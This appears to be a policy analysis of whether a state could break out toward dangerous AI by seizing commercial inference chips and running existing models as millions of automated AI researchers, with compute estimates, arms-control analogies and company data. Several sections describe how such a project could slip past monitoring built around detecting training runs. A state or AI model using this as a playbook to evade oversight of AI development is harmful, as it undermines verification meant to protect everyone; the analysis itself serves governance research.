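# Running Existing AI Models on AI Research at Scale: Could a State Break Out Without a New Training Run?

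## What is a breakout without a training run?

In arms control, a breakout is a state's rapid move from activity that other states tolerate to a weapon that they do not. A breakout in artificial intelligence (AI) would produce a capability strong enough to upset the balance of power between major states. Proposals to prevent this focus mostly on detecting very large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. A state might be able to avoid such a run by taking over the many specialized chips that already power commercial AI services and using them to run existing models on AI research. The project might get far before a rival noticed, or it might stall because further progress required a large training run after all.

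### Training, inference and the chips they share

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The weights are set by an automated process called training, which tries the model on examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Engineers state the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

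Inference is the use of the finished model. When a customer types a question, a computer passes it through the weights to produce an answer, and the weights don't change. A company can load copies of one model onto thousands of chips to answer many customers at once. These chips, usually spread over many data centers, make up its inference fleet.

Both kinds of work consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most AI chips can do either. What a chip does depends on the software and weights its operator has loaded. Repairing the code of a shop's website takes the same kind of arithmetic as repairing the code of an AI experiment, so an operator can move a fleet of chips from one to the other within hours, without building anything. Moving the fleet to a large training run is harder, because thousands of chips must then constantly exchange results over very fast links, which a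 fleet for customer service may lack.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper by the economist Li Gan, presents a formal model which assumes that a leading laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. In Gan's illustrative figures, a laboratory working at full speed gives half its computing power to research on stronger models and 5 percent to safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. With those figures, a government that moved the customers' share to research on stronger models could nearly double the computing power for that research without buying more chips.

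### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

Breakout time began as a nuclear measure. It commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association explained in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this amount a "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms. Calculating the time is then close to arithmetic, though analysts still disagree about the inputs: how many centrifuges the country has, how well they work, how much uranium it holds and how far it has already enriched it.

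In 2013 Iran's breakout time was about two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted enrichment to 5,060 early-model centrifuges for ten years and capped the stock of low-enriched uranium, which together lengthened the breakout time to about twelve months. The Washington Institute reported that American negotiators wanted a full year because it would leave time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force. Breakout time is useful because it measures how long the other side has to do this.

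In 2013, Iran held about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Reaching that level takes about 90 percent of the effort of enriching uranium to weapons grade, so the stockpile would have given Iran a long head start in any dash for weapons-grade material. Trained AI models may be a similar stockpile. Their developers have already done the expensive part, and they hold the models openly for ordinary commercial reasons. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the effort remains.

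Nuclear breakout time also doesn't include the time needed to build a weapon. After producing the material, Iran would still have had to shape a metal core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association noted a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that put Iran six months from having the material and about two years from having a bomb. Breakout time doesn't measure intent either. Iran's fell to between three and six months in 2020, while the US State Department judged that Tehran had not decided to build a bomb. After an AI breakout, a state would similarly still have to turn a capability in a data center into a weapon in the field.

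*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) applies the term to AI, defining it as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement or monitoring. For a state using an inference fleet, this period runs from the decision to go beyond tolerated activity until the state has the forbidden capability.

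The analogy is weakest at the end point of the breakout clock, because AI has no equivalent of a significant quantity. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they set the limits in their draft treaty low. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but AI "escapes easy counting", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which adds that present methods of assessing what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. AI researchers also disagree about whether a line is worth drawing. One participant in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway progress that people fear.

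Any quantity that negotiators agreed on would also go out of date. Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium stays equally dangerous from one decade to the next, whereas better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations every year. The stock of chips grows too, and Gan models the effect of that growth alone. Two countries pause AI development with the follower six months behind the leader, and both keep installing chips, so that computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier in secret. Two years later it would need 5.74 months, although neither side has broken the agreement. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, and the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction of the change depends less on those figures. An agreement that lets chips accumulate shortens the warning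 it was supposed to provide, and the Iran deal limited centrifuges as well as uranium for the same reason.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI chips remain in place, breakout time may be too short for other countries to intervene. If the world dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

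### Deterrence by sabotage

A different proposal would not need a treaty, at least at first. In early 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It argues that a state racing to build AI far beyond human ability threatens its rivals, because the state may dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and they will suffer along with everyone else if it loses control. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

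MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. It threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) likens MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) ranks the possible actions from least to most severe: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI.

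In their MAIM proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, and they want states to spare data centers that merely run consumer services from attack. They argue that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell the two apart. Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that rivals could see enough to do so.

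No group of states has agreed to such a regime, and Barnett and Scher found no international consensus on any particular red line for AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, could not tell whether MAIM describes how states will behave or recommends how they should. Both readings have support. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises, and they recommend inspections and agreed escalation steps to make this less dangerous. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay for a general audience, urges the United States to adopt MAIM as policy.

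The distinction between acceptable use and destabilizing projects matters most for a breakout through inference, because the distinction depends on how people use the chips. Running a fleet of chips to answer customers' questions is acceptable use. If the operator has the same chips and model design a better model, they become part of a destabilizing project, even though the buildings may not change at all. MIRI makes a related criticism of MAIM, that the distance from tolerated work, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage may be extremely short.

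### The route and its two cases

The state first commandeers the chip fleet. It may cut customers off, or ration their access while appearing to run the service as usual. It can then use the chips in three ways.

The most ambitious use of a fleet of model copies is AI research. The copies work as agents, meaning that software lets them take actions in sequence and see the results. They read papers, propose ideas, write code, run tests and pass their findings to other copies. Another use is to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by a model instead of people. The fleet might generate millions of problems with worked solutions, check the solutions and keep the correct ones. The remaining use is test-time reasoning, in which the operator uses much more inference on one hard problem. The operator can let the model reason for longer, have it make many attempts or divide the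 problem among agents.

Test-time reasoning, synthetic data generation and AI research can all run as inference, but their results become useful at different times. Test-time reasoning produces answers that can be used immediately, such as a flaw in a rival's military software. Synthetic data is of little use to the project until someone trains a model on it. AI research can produce both immediate and delayed benefits. A faster program for running the model helps the same day because it lets the same chips run more copies, while a better training method helps only once it is used in a training run. Even testing such a method usually requires training a small model.

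Because of these differences, two cases need to be kept apart. In the unchanged-weights case, the state runs existing models and does no training at all, not even of small test models. Any improvement must come from outside the weights, through longer reasoning, better tools, more efficient software, or better ways of organizing the agents. In the small-run case, the state does train models, but only in runs too small for its rivals to detect. It can then test research ideas properly, adjust an existing model on synthetic data, or use distillation, in which a model learns to produce directly what a slower system reached by long reasoning. The upper limit on these runs depends on how well rivals can detect training, so it is not a fixed number of FLOP.

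Controls that start from training can miss a breakout that uses unchanged weights. In the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring begins by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and a fleet running unchanged weights would appear compliant at that step. Laws that apply only above a threshold of training computation would miss it too. Scher and colleagues say that their framework concentrates on preventing training. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference, or could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. The draft treaty also bans research toward superintelligence, which would make the project illegal, but the ban relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and a workforce of AI agents would leave investigators fewer people to interview.

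A state could also use its fleet to prepare in secret for a large training run and begin that run at the last moment. This would not count as a breakout without a training run, but it would still weaken a warning system based on detecting training, because the state would have done much of the work before the run triggered a warning.

### Three yardsticks for "destabilizing"

Breakout time has no meaning without a defined endpoint. MIRI faults *Superintelligence Strategy* for never defining its red line precisely, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with ambiguous lines, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids. Ambiguity may suit a government that wants to deter, but estimating breakout time requires a more precise definition. Three yardsticks cover most of what people in this debate fear.

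**Fully automated AI research** is the threshold that proponents of MAIM suggest. They call it an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AIs autonomously designs its successors, unlike today's research by people with AI assistance. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs. A state could cross this threshold in the unchanged-weights case, since designing a successor takes only inference, even if building one takes training. The danger is that a software intelligence explosion might follow, in which better software speeds up the search for still better software on a fixed stock of chips. But the threshold is hard to pinpoint because AI agents take over research work gradually, and MIRI warns that a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

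**A decisive military or cyber capability** would let its owner disarm or defeat a major rival. MIRI's example is a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense that nothing gets through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. A decisive capability is a lower bar than Barnett and Scher's "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one actor dominate the world unchallenged. It also differs from automated research, because a state might achieve it through long reasoning on a narrow military problem, without any general improvement in its AI.

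**Superintelligence** is the highest bar. Barnett and Scher define it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities (economic, scientific and military). It exceeds artificial general intelligence, which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

The importance of the choice of yardstick depends on the time between automated research and superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If so, a state could cross the recursion line and remain exposed to sabotage for a long time before it had anything decisive. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that the interval could shrink to days or weeks, which would leave a rival that waited for proof of automated research almost no time to act.

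## How many AI researchers could a commercial fleet run?

The number of AI researchers a state could run on an inference fleet depends on how much arithmetic each copy of the model needs. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the chips do two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them, called its active parameters, for each token.

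Dividing the operations that a fleet performs each second by the operations that one copy needs gives the number of copies that can run at once:

copies = (chips × operations per second × utilization) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

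### A worked example

OpenAI's fleet makes a good example because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, used that disclosure in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) to estimate that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips to H100 equivalents by their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

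OpenAI used about half of its computing power, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, to serve customers in 2025. For the other inputs, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes utilization of 5 to 30 percent and guesses that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, had 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. Leading models generated about 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user in spring 2026, according to spot checks in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

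With 15 percent utilization, 100 billion active parameters and 40 tokens per second, the calculation runs as follows:

- The fleet performs 870,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.15, or about 2.6 × 10^20 useful operations per second.
- One copy needs 2 × 10^11 × 40, or 8 × 10^12 operations per second.
- The fleet can therefore run about 33 million copies.

The least favorable values for utilization and model size reduce this to about 4 million copies, and the most favorable raise it to 130 million.

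### Why memory lowers the count

The formula covers arithmetic but not memory. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, and many copies running side by side can share that work. But each copy also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text it has read and written so far. The chips must fetch those results again for each new token, and copies can't share them. The longer the text, or context, the larger the cache and the fewer copies a rack of chips can serve. The model also has to process its input before it writes anything, and a research agent's input may include papers, thousands of lines of code and logs of earlier tests.

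Epoch AI modeled these limits for Kimi K2.6 and adjusted the result to match 111 benchmark runs on real chips. The calculation covers 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assumes each request produces 1,000 tokens. The last column below shows Epoch's totals scaled down to OpenAI's customer share, at 35 tokens per second per copy.

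| Input per request | Output of 3.4 million Blackwell chips | Copies on OpenAI's customer share |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | about 62 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second | about 19 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion tokens per second | about 1.6 million |

For the same model and speed, the simple formula gives nearly 120 million copies, about 75 times the figure for the longest context. Research agents belong toward the bottom of the table because requests in AI-assisted programming average about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand.

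Epoch's setup probably underestimates how many copies could run with long contexts. It makes the model process the whole input afresh for every 1,000 tokens of output, whereas an agent that keeps its cache between steps can skip much of that work. However, OpenAI's best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would make the table's counts too high. A reasonable estimate for a fleet of this size is a few million copies, perhaps ten or twenty million. Epoch also finds that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold per year, so counts for late 2025 are already too low for late 2026.

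### From copies to human researchers

Converting copies of a model into an equivalent number of people requires assumptions about speed, working hours and quality. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, or about 8 per second. A copy that writes 40 tokens per second is about five times as fast as a person, and working 24 hours a day instead of eight triples its output. If a token from a model were worth as much as a token of human thought, one copy would do the work of about 14 people.

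Models usually need more tokens than that. On software tasks used by the AI evaluation organization METR, GPT-5 typically spent 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. At 40 tokens per second, a copy takes between 42 minutes and seven hours to do such a task, so it may be slower than the person it replaces. Running around the clock, it does between 0.4 and 4 person-days of work per day. The 33 million copies in the worked example could equal 14 million people or 470 million, depending only on how many tokens a model needs to do a day of human work. For the 1.6 million copies with the longest contexts, the range is 600,000 to 20 million.

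Epoch estimated that the 480,000 H100-equivalents it thought OpenAI was using for inference in 2025 could run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. It describes the estimate as speculative and limits it to tasks that AI can already do. The effective number could be lower still, because the number of copies doesn't determine the quality of their results. If only one in ten results were as good as a human researcher's, and sorting the good from the bad took no time or compute, 7 million workers would be worth 700,000.

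Still, the bottom of Epoch's range is forty times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies. Epoch estimates that staff at around 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers.

Two scenarios in the literature use smaller workforces of much faster researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. A model of the software intelligence explosion assumes 30,000 expert-level AIs at 30 times human speed. Multiplying number by speed gives 1 million and 900,000 human-speed researchers, respectively. Epoch's central estimate for a single company's inference chips is about seven times as high. The demanding assumptions in these scenarios are therefore expert quality and speeds beyond those of current services, rather than total output.

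A million slow researchers can't fully substitute for 10,000 fast ones when each step of the work depends on the one before. Thirty times the speed of human thought is about 250 tokens per second, and 100 times is about 830. An operator can speed up each copy by running fewer copies on a rack, though this reduces total output. But a model normally generates one token per step, and Epoch's fit to real benchmarks implies about 5 milliseconds of overhead per step however few copies share the rack, which caps each copy at 200 tokens per second. A common technique, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, can roughly triple the speed, to perhaps 600 tokens per second. On these racks, 30 times human speed looks feasible, but 100 times does not unless the model can finish a task in fewer tokens than a person needs.

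### More reasoning, fewer copies

The operator can also use some of the fleet's capacity for test-time reasoning, which leaves less for additional copies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) starts from a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. If the model needs 100 times more inference per task to reach the desired quality, the operator can either run 1 percent as many tasks at once or keep all the copies running and let each task take 100 times longer. In both cases, the fleet finishes 1 percent as much work per day.

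A hundredfold increase would reduce the 33 million copies in the worked example to 330,000. Epoch's 7 million digital workers would fall to 70,000, which is still several times the staff of the frontier companies. Epoch's figure already accounts for the reasoning that GPT-5 ordinarily did, because the token counts from METR's tasks include it, so Ord's reduction applies only to reasoning beyond that.

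As Ord points out, an operator can fit the amount of reasoning to the task, so a well-run project would seldom need long reasoning on every task. If 1 percent of tasks get 100 times the usual inference and the rest get the usual amount, total demand roughly doubles. The fleet then completes about half as many tasks, compared with 1 percent as many if every task got 100 times the inference. The state could reserve long reasoning for work such as choosing research directions or finding the flaw in a proof, and assign routine coding to copies that use less reasoning.

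### How AI companies divide their chips

OpenAI had the largest fleet of the five American developers that Epoch AI covers, though its lead over Google DeepMind is within the margin of error.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
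| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Only part of each fleet serves customers, and companies disclose little about the division. Epoch based its even split for OpenAI in 2025 on reported figures, and the research share was higher in 2024. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing provides official figures, but in dollars instead of chips. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

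Other figures in circulation are assumptions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) mock up a disclosure they would like companies to publish, in which a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to research on more capable AI and 19 percent to customers, with 7 percent idle. Gan's figure of 45 percent for customers is also a model input.

The more of its computing a company already uses for research, the less a state gains by redirecting the rest. Redirecting all of it multiplies research computing by one plus the ratio of the customers' share to the research share. OpenAI's even split gives a factor of 2. If Anthropic uses a third of its computing for customers and two-thirds for research, the factor is 1.5, and the split in Larsen and Dean's mock-up gives 1.3. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year. At that pace, it doubles in six months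 and grows 1.3-fold in a little over two. Commandeering one company's customer chips would therefore give the state the equivalent of two to six months of normal growth.

Moving chips from customers to research could increase the number of AI researchers by a larger factor than it increases total research computing, because research chips also train models and run experiments. Epoch found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its chips to run AI agents for its own research and half to serve customers. Moving the customers' half to research agents would give the company six times as many. The extra agents would then compete with other experiments for chips whenever they tested an idea.

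Pooling several companies' fleets would provide far more compute than redirecting one. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, seven times the research half of OpenAI's fleet. That was less than half of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then, with perhaps 16 million in operation. The rest have other uses, including cloud services, smaller developers' models and social media recommendation systems. A government with enough authority could take those chips too.

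### Law, weights and lost customers

In the United States, the government's easiest course would be to buy the capacity. If a company refused, the president could try to invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which has allowed presidents to require firms to put national defense contracts ahead of other customers and to allocate services and facilities. Applying it to an entire inference fleet would go well beyond its usual use, and a company could challenge the order in court. Seizing the fleet would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Congress could authorize a seizure, but a public debate there would end the project's secrecy.

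China's government has broader formal powers. Its National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities after it orders a mobilization, and owners must comply. The Communist Party also has informal influence over large technology companies, which may make a public order unnecessary.

Controlling the chips is not enough to control the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A cooperative developer could redirect its rented chips by changing what it runs on them. But cloud companies also serve both developers' models to their own customers, on chips the developers don't control. Epoch AI estimates that including these chips would increase each developer's fleet by around 25 percent.

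If the developer resisted, the state would also need the model's weights. These are easy to move. In the compressed form that Epoch AI assumes, Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers restrict access to weights for that reason. The state would also want the software that runs the model efficiently and the engineers who maintain it, since poor software can waste much of a fleet's capacity. With an openly downloadable model, the state would already have access to the weights, but the model would be somewhat less capable. In May 2026, Epoch rated Kimi K2.6, then the best open model on its index, about level with what GPT-5 had achieved in August 2025. Moonshot AI has since released the larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

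Cutting off customers would be expensive. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, a year without customers would cost $68 billion in revenue, less than a tenth of annual American military spending. The company would still owe its bills, and a government that wanted it to survive would have to pay them. Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for the same quarter at $9.9 billion, and its purchase and lease commitments due within the following twelve months at $69.8 billion.

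The harm would spread to Anthropic's customers. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with the company over the previous year, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. Many have built the model into their products and daily work. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte has made it available to more than 470,000 employees.

Rationing customers' use would be cheaper. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use the service at other times, because demand was straining its capacity. A state could tighten such limits, take over idle chips at night, or move customers to a smaller model that needs less computation per token. Each would free only part of the fleet.

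### The American and Chinese fleets

The United States has the much larger pool of chips to draw on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google owned the most. Their share comes to about 14 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, although some of those chips are in data centers abroad.

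These figures give only an upper limit on how many chips China owned. Everyone outside the five American companies owned 29 percent, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, but that group includes SpaceXAI, smaller American cloud companies and the rest of the world as well as China. The count covers Huawei's Ascend chips, all of which Epoch AI (2026) assigns to Chinese customers. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centers, but Beijing could not count on keeping them once the host government objected.

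A smaller fleet would hurt China most in the work that needs the most computing power, such as training and large experiments. It would matter less for the number of AI researchers. Using the same scaling as in the table above, one-tenth of the ceiling (580,000 H100-equivalents) could run about a million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 with contexts of 128,000 tokens. If each copy did only 0.4 person-days of work per day, together they would do the work of about 400,000 people, compared with roughly 10,000 employees at the frontier companies.

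## How much AI research can current models do on their own?

A fleet with the working capacity of 400,000 people is useful to a state only if the copies can do the work the project needs. In AI research, current models write most of the code and run many of the experiments. They can also plan a series of experiments if they are given a goal and a way to score the results. People at the leading companies still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. A state would find it much harder to find a thousand more people with that kind of experience than to commandeer a million chips.

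A typical project begins with a question, such as whether changing the order of a model's training examples would make it better at algebra. A researcher designs an experiment to answer it, perhaps one that compares two small models whose training differs only in that order. Someone then writes the code, runs it, fixes what breaks, interprets the scores and judges whether the idea is worth testing at a larger scale.

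### Coding and running experiments

Models have gone furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Many but not all of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

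Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A copy of Claude grades the work. The engineers also choose which problems to hand over, so the rate may be lower on the problems they keep.

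Running an experiment involves a lot of troubleshooting, and models are good at it. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar evidence. Several of the company's teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

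Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that a real training run would become 52 times faster.

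This skill would help a state even if it left the model's weights unchanged. An agent can use the same method to rewrite and time the code that runs a finished model, and each speedup lets the same chips run more copies. The speedups would probably be much smaller than in Anthropic's test, because companies that sell inference have already worked hard to make that code efficient.

Public benchmarks can no longer measure much of this progress. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. That length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two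 years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Both tests cover parts of research, but in both somebody else has already decided what to do. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research.

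### Designing experiments toward a fixed goal

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did all the work of answering a research question. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A weak model's labels contain mistakes, and a strong model that trains on them may learn the mistakes too. The weak model's performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. A good supervision method gets the strong model most of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

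Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of that gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings with one another and tried again, for a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing costs. They spent about ten times as long on the problem as the two people, who would have put in perhaps 80 hours in a week. But a state with an inference fleet would have plenty of agent-hours, and these cost only about $22 each. A more serious limitation is that the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

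When ideas can be scored, an agent can try fifty and keep the best without having to predict which one is good. A million agents can try far more, so a fleet can make up for some lack of insight through the number of ideas it tests, as long as the score measures the project's goal and each test uses few resources.

### Judging what to pursue

Anthropic has tested whether models can make the small day-to-day decisions of a researcher. From sessions in early 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, it picked 129 moments at which the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview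 won 64 percent in April 2026.

The human had chosen poorly at these moments. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Together, the results imply that a model choosing every step would beat the researcher more often than not only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. This estimate is crude because it leaves out middling choices and treats every win as equally valuable. It also uses Anthropic's own researchers as the standard. A state with few experts would compare the model with whoever else it could find, and the model might be the better choice.

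OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, and thinks people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI also classified the text its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August 2026, using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. Every category grew, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. On its own, that is weak evidence that the agents do little planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program.

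Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it appears to. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, a few people could choose the directions while agents did nearly everything else. The argument is plausible for a company that already has those people and a working program for them to direct. It's less plausible for a newcomer, since even routine progress requires somebody to decide which of many possible fixes should get a large share of the chips. According to CSET, experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and new data may not settle their disagreement.

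### What the companies report

By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, lists this figure first among its evidence that AI is automating AI research.

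Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The 26 percent figure is a measure of the first kind, and it depends on how closely people supervised the work. A person still oversees work done under high-level supervision, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research would continue without its staff. A quarter of the work also may not produce a quarter of the progress, since the decisions people still make may matter most. Anthropic calculated the figure itself and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures in future.

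OpenAI measures activity differently. By mid-August, its research organization was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure time and tokens, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake still adds a full workday to the total.

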